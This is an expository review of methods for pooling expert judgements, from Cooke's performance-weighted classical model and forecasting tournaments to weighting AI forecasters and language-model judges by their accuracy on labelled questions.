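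Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani ran a much more extensive test in 2014. For each of 62 studies, they tried every possible split of the seed questions, using from one to all but one for training, which makes 1,022 splits for a study with ten seeds. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 45 of the 62 studies, and Cooke reports that its combined score was on average 2.46 times as high. (This and the other mean ratios below are geometric means, in which a study that doubles the score cancels one that halves it.) To reduce computing time, they had divided some large studies into several smaller ones with the same experts. Colson and Cooke later dropped the divided studies, along with any that were also in their own newer collection, and found that performance weighting did better in 31 of the remaining 40.

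That newer collection held 33 studies completed between 2006 and March 2015. Colson and Cooke corrected some minor errors in Eggstaff's program and ran it on these studies. With 80% of the seeds used for training, performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33, with a mean ratio of 1.44. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the collection to 49 studies. Performance weighting did better in 42 of them, with a mean ratio of 1.63. If the methods were equally good, the chance of it doing better in at least 42 would be about two in ten million.

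The size of the training set matters a good deal. Colson and Cooke give these results for their 33 studies:

| Share of seeds used for training | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies with performance weighting ahead | 22 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 25 |
| Mean ratio of combined scores | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.28 | 1.31 | 1.38 | 1.44 | 1.53 |

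Chance alone could easily produce 19 or 20 wins out of 33. Colson and Cooke prefer the 80% split because its weights are steadier and closer to the ones a study would use, and they attribute the rising ratio to better weights.

But the test sets shrink as the training sets grow, and this can also raise the ratio. A study with ten seeds has only two left for testing, although Cooke recommended at least eight in 2013. Two seeds seldom show that a pool is overconfident, and the pool still receives the full information score for its narrow intervals. The next table shows the mean accuracy score of a calibrated pool and of one whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time. The figures for five and ten seeds come from Cooke's simulations, and those for two seeds from a direct calculation.

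| Test seeds | Calibrated pool | Overconfident pool | Information the overconfident pool needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.7 times as much |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 2.2 times as much |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 3.4 times as much |

A study of health-insurance grants in Nebraska shows how much difference this can make. On all ten seeds, the performance-weighted panel was badly overconfident, with an accuracy of 0.03 against 0.37 for the equal-weighted panel. It lost clearly, despite having twice the information. This was the only one of the 33 studies in which performance weighting lost on its training seeds. But on test sets of two seeds, the performance-weighted panel's combined score was 1.73 times that of the equal-weighted panel, so the study is counted among the 26 wins.

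### What the weights gain and what they lose

Across the 49 studies, performance weighting had a higher combined score than equal weighting but lower statistical accuracy out of sample, with a mean of 0.43 compared with 0.54. A reader who values only statistical accuracy would therefore choose equal weights. Performance weighting had the higher combined score because its information was about twice as high, and 80% of the accuracy times double the information gives a score ratio of about 1.6.

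Cooke and colleagues call the loss modest and think the extra information more than makes up for it. A mean p-value is hard to interpret. On test sets of two or three seeds, a pool whose 90% intervals contained the truth about 88% of the time would average about 0.54, and one whose intervals contained it about 75% of the time would average about 0.43. This assumes that misses fall equally above and below the intervals, and it ignores differences between studies. By this estimate, equal weights gave nearly calibrated intervals, while performance weights gave intervals about half as wide that missed the truth perhaps twice as often as they should have.

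Whether that is a good exchange depends on the decision. An engineer building a dyke high enough for all but the worst 5% of floods needs the 95% figure to be accurate. Someone comparing two treatments may learn nothing from intervals so wide that they overlap completely, and might accept more misses to get narrower ones.

Accuracy dominates the combined score when it ranks individual experts, but two pools built from the same experts usually differ much less in accuracy, so information often determines which pool scores higher. Performance weighting can still score better on accuracy, as it did in 13 of Cooke's 26 comparisons from 2008. Equal weighting scored better in seven, and six were ties.

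Some users want only a single best estimate. In Eggstaff's tests, the median of the performance-weighted pool was closer to the truth than the median of the equally weighted pool in 74% of 75 million predictions. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the predictions reuse the same seeds. The studies with the most seeds also dominate the count, since each extra seed doubles the number of splits. An earlier study at Delft, which Cooke cites, found no significant difference between the two methods on this measure.

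Much of the improvement in best estimates seems to come from asking experts for ranges at all. Cooke and colleagues compared three estimates: a plain average of the experts' medians, the median of the equally weighted pool, and the median of the performance-weighted pool. The plain average's errors were 1.46 times those of the equally weighted pool and 1.65 times those of the performance-weighted pool. Weighting by performance thus reduced the equally weighted pool's errors by only about 12%, even though it was tested on the same seeds used to set the weights. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, but both pools had medians close to 200, because a few very high guesses can raise an average a lot without moving the pooled median much.

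### Where the weights failed

The worst result for performance weighting among the 33 studies came from a panel on the effectiveness of surgical procedures, listed in the data set as "San Diego". Eight experts answered ten seed questions. When all ten were used for both training and testing, performance weighting had a combined score of 0.61, against 0.36 for equal weighting. In cross-validation it did worse than equal weighting at every size of training set, and with 80% of the seeds used for training, its score was 0.44 times that of equal weighting. An analyst who looked only at the first comparison would have picked the wrong method. Performance weighting also did worse at 80% in six other studies, including panels on volcanic eruptions, ice sheets and underground gas pipes, though one of the six was nearly a draw.

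The San Diego panel had no good experts. Its best member had a statistical accuracy of 0.03 and a combined score of 0.04. Cooke uses another study, with eight poor experts, to describe how one member of such a panel can do well on a seed question or two by luck, get most of the weight, and then do badly on the rest.

Of the features Colson and Cooke tested, the best predictor of success out of sample was the statistical accuracy of the best expert, with a rank correlation of 0.50. The number of experts and the number of seeds had almost no predictive value. In the larger collection, the mean ratio was 2.1 where the best expert's accuracy was above 0.5 and 1.2 where it was below. The mean ratio was also higher in studies that gave all the weight to the best expert (2.0) than in the others (1.4). These gaps are probably somewhat too large, because the researchers identified the best expert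 using all the seeds, including those in the test sets. Lin and Cheng also tested the best expert out of sample and found that this expert did significantly worse than either kind of pool.

Even where performance weighting does better on average, the weights may be unstable. The 2018 polar ice-sheet study had 16 seeds, which allow 560 different training sets of 13. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these sets, and for seven of them the weight ranged from none of the total to all of it, depending on which three seeds the researchers left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation therefore supports the weighting method but not the particular weights a study produces. Anyone acting on the ice-sheet results has to rely on one set of weights, so the average performance across the 560 training sets offers them limited reassurance.

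Colson and Cooke suggest that analysts run the 80% test routinely and consider equal weights for any panel that fails it. This would have identified the problem in San Diego but not in Nebraska, where following the test would mean choosing the overconfident panel.

### Scrambling the experts

Differences between experts might be just noise. An expert may have been tired, or unlucky in the choice of seeds. Cooke and his co-authors call this the random expert hypothesis and test it by shuffling the answers within each panel. To create a "scrambled expert", a computer takes the answer to each seed from a randomly chosen member of the panel. It uses every answer exactly once, so a panel of 15 real experts becomes 15 scrambled ones, and the equally weighted pool stays the same. If the differences between experts were noise, the real panel should look like a typical scrambled one.

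A small example shows what the test can detect. Suppose four experts each answer ten seed questions. All ten true values fall inside the first expert's 90% intervals, five above the medians and five below, which gives an accuracy score of 0.55. Each of the other three experts misses six times and scores 0.002, so the panel averages 0.14. If scrambling spreads the 18 misses evenly, everyone misses four or five times, the best score falls to about 0.10, and the average falls to about 0.06. If a real panel scores well above its scrambled versions, its misses must be concentrated in particular experts.

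Cooke and colleagues made 1,000 scrambled versions of each of their 49 panels. If experts' scores were only random noise, the real panel's average accuracy should exceed the 95th percentile of the scrambled ones in about 2.45 studies. It did so in 20. The probability of this by chance is less than one in ten trillion, so the scores clearly contain something besides noise. The worst scores were harder to reproduce by scrambling than the best ones, so the evidence for persistently bad experts is stronger than the evidence for persistently good ones.

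Scrambling uses all the seeds at once, which makes it a more powerful test than cross-validation, but a narrower one. It rules out only luck that varies from one answer to the next. An expert who was tired for the whole session would still look persistently bad, even if they would have done fine the following week. Seeds that share a cause create a similar problem. An expert who misjudged the Dutch property market in one quarter would probably misjudge it in all four, and that one mistake would look like a lasting trait.

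Rejecting the random expert hypothesis doesn't rule out equal weighting, although the three authors argue that equal weighting can be as good as performance weighting only if the hypothesis is true. Experts can differ in lasting ways while ten seeds are too few to show reliably who the better ones are, and equal weights can then still win, as they did in seven of the 49 studies.

The authors estimate that the hypothesis may be true in about a fifth of the studies, because the 49 p-values for average accuracy add up to 10.64. This method gives too low a figure, since a p-value averages 0.5 where the hypothesis is true. If it were true in all 49 studies, the p-values would add up to about 24.5, and the method would put the share at only half. Allowing for this, the hypothesis could be true in as many as 21 studies, or 43%, and performance weights in those panels would reflect only noise.

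### Who ran the tests

Cooke invented the classical model and wrote or co-wrote the favourable tests of 2008, 2017 and 2020. Mazzuchi worked on the 2014 and 2020 tests. The less favourable results came from Clemen and from Lin and Cheng, who were outside this group. But they also used leave-one-out, while the group used larger test sets, so it's impossible to say how much of the disagreement comes from the method and how much from who applied it. The data are public, so anyone could write a program to check.

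The group has also published a correction that weakened its own case. In 2011, a team led by Franco Flandoli, which included Willy Aspinall, tested five data sets and generally found performance weighting ahead on statistical accuracy. Cooke reviewed the team's program and found that it set the cut-off incorrectly. For a panel on Vesuvius, that program had put performance weighting narrowly ahead, at 0.377 against 0.365, whereas the program Cooke trusts put it well behind, at 0.231 against 0.380.

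Cooke defends the combined score (accuracy times information) as the measure of success by replying that weights based on a score need not do best on that score. In one comparison, a pool that weighted its experts by likelihood had no better likelihood than the pools with performance weights and equal weights. This shows that such weights don't win automatically, but not that the combined score is the right measure for a decision-maker. With any measure that valued accuracy more highly, the out-of-sample advantage of performance weights would be smaller or might disappear.

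Hemming and colleagues tested the model on experts from outside the Delft collection. They used forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find, made by 58 volunteers working in eight groups. The volunteers answered 13 questions, and later monitoring provided the correct answers. Performance weights could improve the groups' judgements but were not guaranteed to. The researchers recommend trying both kinds of weighting on the seed questions and leave decision-makers to judge whether the extra work is worthwhile.

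### The dispute with Bolger and Rowe

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued against any unequal weighting in an exchange with Cooke in *Risk Analysis*. They thought it unlikely to bring significant benefits because expertise is so hard to measure reliably and validly. A reliable measure would rank the experts in much the same order on another set of seed questions, and a valid one would reflect knowledge of the subject rather than, for example, a general habit of giving wide intervals.

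*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) doubts the reliability of the results partly because it considers ten seed questions too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated. It calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The classical model mostly relies on much larger differences, which ten seeds usually reveal, so the objection is weaker than that figure suggests. It is stronger when the optimised cut-off is used to choose between several good experts, as it was for the panel on Asian carp.

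In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Cooke objects that Bolger and Rowe evaluated the method without using the extensive public data on how experts performed. Bolger and Rowe reply in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experimental evidence can determine whether unequal weights are useful.

The panel records have limits that cross-validation cannot remove. The analysts chose the seed questions, usually in similar formats, and then tested the weights on more questions of the same kind. In an experiment, a researcher could use target questions with known answers, vary how closely the seed questions resemble them, and find the point at which the weights stop helping.

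*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an early experiment in which Cooke's group compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. The teachers scored significantly better on both calibration and information when the questions were technical, but the two groups did not differ significantly on general knowledge. The scores therefore seem to reflect knowledge of a field and not just a talent for stating probabilities. But the experiment did not test whether giving the teachers more weight would have improved a panel's answers.

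## What forecasting tournaments show, and the case for equal weights

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, and the organisers score these forecasts once the outcomes are known. Unlike Cooke's panels, a tournament covers hundreds of questions over several years, so an analyst can set weights using one year's scores and test them on the next year's events.

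The best-known tournament began in 2011. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, had five university-based teams predict geopolitical, economic and military events. Over four years, thousands of people made more than a million forecasts. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania.

### Picking good forecasters

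In a two-year experiment that Scientific American describes, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned participants either to prediction markets, where they bet on outcomes, or to polls, where they stated probabilities and received accuracy scores. Some poll participants worked in teams of up to 15. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues report in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* that market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But the team polls did better than the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with better records, and recalibrated the result. The researchers made all three changes at once, so the comparison can't show how much the performance weights contributed. In Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, Atanasov says they based the weights on people's "behavioral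 patterns" as well as their accuracy.

Hanea, Burgman and colleagues tested selection more directly in a smaller study from the same tournament, *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. In groups of about ten, 150 participants answered 155 questions using a procedure called IDEA. They estimated alone, saw and discussed each other's estimates, and then estimated again in private. In the later years, the researchers put the previous year's best scorers into a "super-group" without telling them. The super-group's average forecast was more accurate than those of the other groups in each of these years, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the advantage may also have come from better discussions among its members.

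Hanea and colleagues had enough data to try Cooke's weights in only one year, 2013–14, and only within the super-group. The weights improved the group's forecasts slightly, but the improvement was not significant and the test was not out of sample. The group's ten members were chosen for their good scores, so they may also have differed too little for weights to matter.

The same data give little support to weighting people by their confidence. Participants stated a range around each probability, but those with narrower ranges were not reliably more accurate. Discussion looks more promising, because most participants' Brier scores improved when they made a second estimate after it. However, no control group made a second estimate without the discussion, so thinking again may have been enough to improve the scores.

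### Weighting people by what they add

*Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) proposes weighting forecasters by how much they improve the crowd's forecast. To measure a forecaster's contribution, the analyst scores the crowd's average forecast with and without that person on each past question, then averages the differences. The method drops forecasters with negative contributions and weights the rest in proportion to their contributions.

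Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 80%, 80% and 20%, and it doesn't happen. Their average is 60%, for a Brier score of 0.36. Without the third person, the average would have been 80% and the score 0.64, so the third person improved the score by 0.28. Each of the others made it worse by 0.11. By this measure, someone who agrees with an accurate crowd gets almost no credit, because the crowd would have been right without them.

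Budescu and Chen tested this on 1,233 volunteers who forecast 104 events on a public website. They calculated weights for the 420 people who had forecast at least ten events. To forecast each event, they used weights calculated from the other events. Their score for a yes-or-no event is 100 times one minus the Brier score, so always answering 50% scores 75.

| Method | People included | Mean score |
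|---|---|---|
| Plain average of everyone | 1,233 | 83.6 |
| Plain average of those with ten or more answers | 420 | 83.7 |
| Plain average of positive contributors | 220 | 86.5 |
| Contribution weights | 220 | 88.3 |
| Weights from past scores | 420 | 77.4 |
| Weights from past scores, top scorers only | 220 | 80.1 |

Contribution weights closed 28% of the gap between the plain average's score and a perfect 100. Weights based on past scores did worse than the plain average. One likely reason is that the volunteers chose their own questions, so a high score could come from picking easy ones. The weights also seem to have been very uneven. On its worst event, the weighted pool of 220 top scorers gave about 95% to the wrong outcome, while the plain average of 420 people never gave a wrong outcome more than about 76%. A pool of that size could hardly be so extreme unless a few people held most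 of the weight. On the median event, though, this pool scored higher than the plain average (89.2 against 87.5). The result is therefore stronger evidence against steep weights than against using past scores.

Budescu and Chen then tested the method on 90 new events, updating the weights as each one resolved. Contribution weights scored 87.9, compared with 83.6 for equal weights, and did better on 71 of the 90 events. Budescu and Chen call the higher score a 39% improvement, but the formula they used for the first 104 events gives 26%. The gain also depends on the scoring rule, and was only 7% on the first 104 events with a logarithmic score.

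Their second study used the probabilities for inflation and economic growth that professional economists gave the European Central Bank every quarter from 1999 to 2011. Spreading the probability evenly over the seven possible ranges would have scored 57.2. For inflation, the plain average scored 57.9 and contribution weights 61.0. For growth, the two methods scored 53.4 and 54.5, both worse than the even spread, since weighting can't supply knowledge that the forecasters lack.

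Skill at forecasting inflation seemed to persist. About 31% of the economists had positive contributions in more than 80% of the periods, and 36% had them in fewer than 20%. The method may have produced some of this persistence, because the weights came from a running average of earlier results. Skill carried over poorly between the two subjects. 41% of the economists contributed positively on one and negatively on the other, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Among the volunteers, contributions in military affairs, policy and politics were more closely related.

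Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied contribution weights to a multi-year geopolitical tournament. In the slides *Contribution weighted model*, Chen reports that the weights work best when the crowd includes forecasters who had training or worked in teams.

### Selecting, weighting and sharpening

Most of the gain in these studies came from leaving people out. In the volunteer study, a plain average of the positive contributors achieved 60% of the improvement, and unequal weights added the other 40%. For inflation, selection accounted for nearly 80% of the improvement. When Budescu and Chen kept fewer than 16 of the best economists, equal weights did better than contribution weights. The best score, 62.6, came from a plain average of the top six, although they chose that group size by trying every size on the same data.

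A third way to improve a pool is to make its forecast more extreme. Suppose two people both start at 50%, see different and independent evidence, and each arrive at 70%. Their average is 70%, but their evidence together justifies 84%. No choice of weights can produce that figure, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts. A common correction replaces the pooled probability $p$ with

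$$\frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a},$$

where $a>1$ pushes the forecast away from 50%. With $a=2$, 70% becomes 84%. If both people had read the same article, 70% would have been right and the correction would make the pool overconfident. The best value of $a$ therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. An analyst has to estimate it from past questions, but it is a single number for the whole pool, whereas performance weighting needs one for each member.

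Selection can also sharpen a forecast, because people who know little often answer close to 50%, and dropping them moves the average towards 0% or 100%. Budescu and Chen did not compare their method with a sharpened plain average, so equal weights might also have achieved part of the 28%.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Simple averages have long done well in forecasting, often against methods that should beat them in theory. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. It arises largely because the theory assumes that analysts know the best weights, when in practice they have to estimate them.

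Take two judges who estimate the same quantity. Neither is biased, and their errors are independent, with variances of 1 and 2. If the better judge gets weight $w$, the variance of the pooled estimate is

$$w^2+2(1-w)^2=\tfrac{2}{3}+3\left(w-\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2.$$

The best weights are 2/3 for the better judge and 1/3 for the other, which give a variance of 0.67, compared with 0.75 for equal weights. An error in the estimated weight adds variance, and if the estimate is off by more than 1/6, the result is worse than with equal weights. An analyst who gives the better judge 90% of the weight therefore does worse than one who ignores the records and weights both equally, despite having correctly identified the better judge.

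How often that happens depends on the number of seed questions. The next table is for normally distributed errors and an analyst who weights each judge in inverse proportion to their mean squared error on the seed questions. The last row shows the result of moving only halfway from equal weights to the estimated ones.

| Number of seeds | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
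| Estimated weights | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Halfway weights | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

In this example, one judge has twice the error variance of the other. The estimated weights do worse than equal weights on average with five seeds and match them with about seven. If the variances were closer, at 1 and 1.2, perfect weights would reduce the pool's variance by less than 1%, and estimated weights would need about 120 seeds to match equal ones.

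Selection is easier because it depends on large differences between judges. If the worse judge's variance is more than three times the better judge's, the better judge alone does better than an equal average of the two. A few questions are enough to reveal a gap that large. This fits the scrambling tests on Cooke's panels, which identified bad experts more clearly than good ones.

Klein and Sprenger make a more general case for unequal weights in *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013). If judges are unbiased and their errors are independent, each judge's best weight is inversely proportional to the variance of their errors. Even inexact weights are better than equal ones if every judge's weight lies between the equal weight and the best one. They are also better if the analyst ranks the judges correctly and doesn't exaggerate the ratio between any two of their best weights.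 Cautious weights are more likely to meet either condition, which is why the halfway rule does well in the table.

The result also holds under some kinds of bias and shared error. If all the judges have the same bias, unequal weights leave it unchanged and keep their advantage. If the judges' errors are positively correlated, the weights still help as long as the better judges' errors are less correlated with everyone else's. The weights can reduce accuracy if they favour judges with a larger bias, such as one who makes the same error every time. An analyst can use these theorems to work out when a given set of weights would help, but checking the conditions requires knowing how accurate the judges are, which has to be estimated from the seeds.

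### Teams of AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported this in July 2026. The forecasting platform Metaculus has found a similarly small gap in its FutureEval tournaments, which compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten AI bots.

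After the spring 2026 season, in which 173 bots competed on 297 questions, Metaculus explained how it builds the bot team. The professionals answered 99 of the questions. Metaculus ranked the bots on the other 198 and chose the top ten, so it did not test the team on the questions it used to select it. The ranking used peer scores, which compare each bot with the others on the same question and so give no credit for choosing easy ones. Metaculus then weighted the team's members equally. For yes-or-no questions, the team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities, and for numerical questions it was the average of their distributions.

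Metaculus divides the probability the bot team gave to the true outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, takes the logarithm, and multiplies by 100. In spring, the bot team averaged −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for summer, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, which means it gave true outcomes about 11% less probability than the professionals did. Selection clearly matters here, even though taking the median should limit the influence of a few bad members. In spring, the top-ranked bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten all scored around −2, too close together to show which size was best.

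The published spring rankings also give a simple test of whether performance persists. Six of the ten bots chosen on the first set of questions were among the ten best bots on the professionals' 99 questions. If past scores didn't predict later ones, the expected number would be less than one. Part of the overlap reflects how reliably the bots answered every question, because the ranking adds up scores and so favours bots that do.

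The order within the top ten was much less informative. The bot ranked third on the first set came ninth among the bots on the second. Over the whole season, the average scores of the ten leading bots had a standard deviation of about 2 points, roughly what chance would produce if all ten were equally good. Since the bots faced the same questions, there could still be some real differences in skill that this comparison misses. Metaculus's comparison tests selecting bots, not weighting them by score, but weights based on these ten scores would mostly have reflected luck.

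A bot's record also goes out of date. Metaculus runs its own bots with nearly the same prompt each season, and the one using OpenAI's o3 placed second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026 it was outside the top 20, as rivals had adopted newer models and better research tools. Other developers may change their bots during a season, so the system that earned a good score in January may not be the one forecasting in April.

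## Experiments that weight AI models by their record on labelled questions

A language model can answer thousands of seed questions, so an analyst can measure its accuracy precisely. This removes much of the estimation error that makes equal weights hard to improve on. The analyst still has to decide how to convert a model's record into a weight and whether to drop the weaker models.

### The best weights for independent judges

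Suppose that answers A and B are equally likely to be right, and that judge $i$ picks the right one with probability $p_i$, independently of the other judges. By Bayes' rule, the judge's vote for A multiplies the odds on A by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each vote then counts for

$$w_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},$$

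and the answer with the larger total wins. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) credits this log-odds rule to Nitzan and Paroush, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) sets out the derivation in a few lines.

A panel of three judges might have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. A majority vote is right if the first judge and at least one other are right (0.9 × 0.84), or if the first is wrong and both others are right (0.1 × 0.36). That comes to 79%, which is worse than the first judge alone. With log-odds weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, the two weaker judges can't outvote the first even when they agree, so the weighted panel is right 90% of the time.

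*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that no other way of combining independent judges' votes is more accurate. The panel beats its best member unless that member's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined, as it is here. If all the judges are equally accurate, the rule reduces to a majority vote. With $K$ possible answers, the weight becomes $\ln\left[(K-1)\,p_i/(1-p_i)\right]$, so agreement counts for more as $K$ grows. Overruling the 90% judge takes six agreeing 60% judges when there are two options, three when there are four, and two when there are ten, because independent judges are less likely to choose the same wrong answer when there are more options.

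Language models often choose the same wrong answer. Even when Kohli gave two established weighting methods the correct answers, they closed at most 11% of the gap between a nine-model panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent judges of the same quality would have achieved. The log-odds weights are therefore best treated as an ideal case.

### Seven models and an exam

Zheng and Zhang ran the fullest test of seed weights on language models. They used multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which has four options per question, and the harder MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. Each model stated a probability for every option. The researchers scored these probabilities on the seed questions in each subject and used the scores to weight the models' probabilities on the target questions in the same subject.

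Their first panel had three commercial models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. The second added four more: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-OSS 20B and two versions of Qwen 3.5. They compared their weights with a majority vote, an equal average, weights based on each model's log score across all subjects combined, and weights based on its accuracy in each subject. The table gives the results on the target questions of MMLU-Pro. A confident error is a wrong answer that the method gave a probability above 70%.

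| Method | Accuracy, three models | Accuracy, seven models | Mean log score, seven models | Confident errors, seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model (Claude) | 87.77% | 87.97% | −0.601 | 3.3% |
| Majority vote | 86.99% | 84.22% | −0.645 | 5.0% |
| Equal average | 86.02% | 83.81% | −0.636 | 1.8% |
| Log score, all subjects | 86.86% | 86.99% | −0.583 | 1.8% |
| Accuracy, by subject | 86.45% | 85.30% | −0.613 | 1.8% |
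| Log score, by subject | 88.03% | 87.78% | −0.558 | 1.8% |

With three models, the methods had similar accuracy. The gaps were even smaller on the easier MMLU, where all the methods scored between 93.9% and 94.2% and the majority vote scored highest. With seven models on MMLU-Pro, the subject weights beat the equal average by four percentage points. But an equal average of only the three commercial models scored 86.02%, which achieved more than half of that gain without any weights. Adding the four weaker models did not improve the weighted panel's accuracy, which went from 88.03% to 87.78%.

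Claude alone was as accurate as the weighted panel of seven models and far cheaper to run. The panel's probabilities had a better log score than Claude's, and it made confident errors about half as often. On MMLU, the panel's accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 93.6% for the best single model.

The weighted panel was still poorly calibrated. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 17 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, compared with 7 for the majority vote and 14 for Claude. The panel was almost certainly underconfident, since it was right 88% of the time and made few confident errors. Averaging probabilities tends to cause underconfidence, as the forecasting tournaments showed, and weights can't correct it.

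### Panels with bad members

Zheng and Zhang also added artificial members that gave random probabilities, confidently chose a wrong answer, or always picked the same option. As the number of bad members grew, the majority vote and the equal average became much less accurate, while the methods that used weights based on seed questions lost less accuracy. Weights for each subject were only modestly better than a single weight per model, because these members were bad at every subject.

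A second test used members whose ability varied by subject. Five artificial members joined the three commercial models, forming a majority. In one version, the artificial members were reliable except in economics, where they were confidently wrong. Accuracy on the economics questions was 67.4% with an equal average, 84.7% with one weight per model and 88.9% with subject weights. In another version, they were specialists, each good at one subject and unreliable elsewhere. Over all subjects, one weight per model scored 89.4%, below the equal average's 92.6%, because the specialists' poor overall records reduced their influence in the subjects they knew. Subject weights scored 94.2%.

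These panels were much tidier than real ones. In the economics version, the panel reached 97.4% with subject weights, nearly ten points above any real model, so Zheng and Zhang must have built the artificial members from the answer key. The test shows that the method can find a sharp difference between subjects when one exists, but it doesn't measure how often real models differ so sharply. On the panel of seven real models, subject weights improved on a single weight per model by only 0.8 points.

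Subject weights also need more labels than a single weight per model, which can use the seeds from every subject. On the seven-model panel, subject weights scored 85.9% with five seeds per subject, below the 86.5% for single weights. With 50 seeds per subject, subject weights scored 87.4% and single weights scored 86.8%.

### What "Cooke weighting" means here

Zheng and Zhang call their method Cooke weighting, but it has little in common with the classical model. It has no p-value, no information score and no cut-off. Instead, they take each model's mean log score on the seeds, $S_i$, and apply a softmax:

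$$w_i=\frac{e^{\tau S_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tau S_j}},$$

with $\tau=1$. This belongs to the family of added scores that Cooke has argued against since 1991, so the results are not evidence for or against his model.

With $\tau=1$, a model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers, so weaker models are penalised only mildly. On MMLU-Pro, Claude and GPT-5.4 had mean log scores of about −0.6 and −1.15, which gives a weight ratio of $e^{0.55}$, or about 1.7. GPT-5.4 was wrong more than twice as often as Claude and still got more than half as much weight. If the seven models' overall scores set the weights, Claude would get 24% and the weakest model 8%, compared with 14% each under equal weighting. A confidently wrong model that gives the right answer a probability of 1% would get only about a fiftieth of Claude's weight. The method is therefore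 better at limiting a saboteur's influence than at separating good models from mediocre ones.

$\tau$ sets how steeply the weights rise with the score, and no theory fixes its value. Using the total log score instead of the average is the same as setting $\tau$ to the number of seeds, and with 50 seeds it would give Claude nearly a trillion times the weight of GPT-5.4. Zheng and Zhang varied $\tau$ on their artificial panels and found that moderate values helped, while very large ones put too much weight on too few members.

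The choice of $\tau$ also makes the comparison with accuracy weights harder to interpret, because those weights apparently went through the same softmax. Claude was right on 88% of the MMLU-Pro questions and DeepSeek on 62%. Their accuracies give a weight ratio of 1.3, while their log scores give 2.7. Some of the log score's advantage may come from its more unequal weights, and accuracy weights with a larger $\tau$ might have done as well.

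The models in this experiment answered exam questions themselves, whereas an AI judge has to decide whether someone else's answer is right. A model may be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

### Keep every judge, or only the best?

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, tested models as judges on four benchmarks of paired answers, where one answer in each pair is known to be better: JudgeBench (350 pairs and 38 judges), RewardBench (2,985 and 104), RewardBench 2 (1,865 and 174) and LLMBar (419 and 53). Many of the judges were reward models, which are trained to score answers. Li set the judges' weights using half the pairs, tested them on the other half, and repeated this over 100 random splits.

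The weights were log-odds weights with an allowance for short records. A judge that got $c$ of $n$ labelled pairs right had a weight of $\ln\left[(c+1)/(n-c+1)\right]$. Eight right out of ten earns 1.10 and 80 out of 100 earns 1.35, while a judge known to be right 80% of the time would deserve 1.39. Two of the benchmarks gave these results:

| Panel | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench mean log score | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench mean log score |
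|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, all judges | 70.4% | −0.568 | 90.2% | −0.348 |
| Log-odds weights, all judges | 73.9% | −1.224 | 93.6% | −0.411 |
| Log-odds weights, best ten | 78.5% | −0.801 | 95.8% | −0.257 |
| Log-odds weights, best five | 79.3% | −0.589 | 95.9% | −0.214 |
| Log-odds weights, best three | 80.3% | −0.501 | 95.7% | −0.200 |

These figures are good evidence that judges' records on labelled pairs help decide how much to rely on each judge for new pairs of the same kind. Weighting all the judges raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on each benchmark. Keeping only the best three raised it by 10 points on JudgeBench and 5.5 on RewardBench. Dropping the other judges therefore accounted for about two thirds of the gain on JudgeBench but just over a third on RewardBench.

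The weighted panel of all 38 judges was right on 74% of the JudgeBench pairs, but its log score was far worse than −0.693, the score for giving each answer a 50% probability. The log-odds rule adds up the judges' evidence as if they were independent, so when many of them make the same mistake, the panel gives a wrong answer a probability close to 1.

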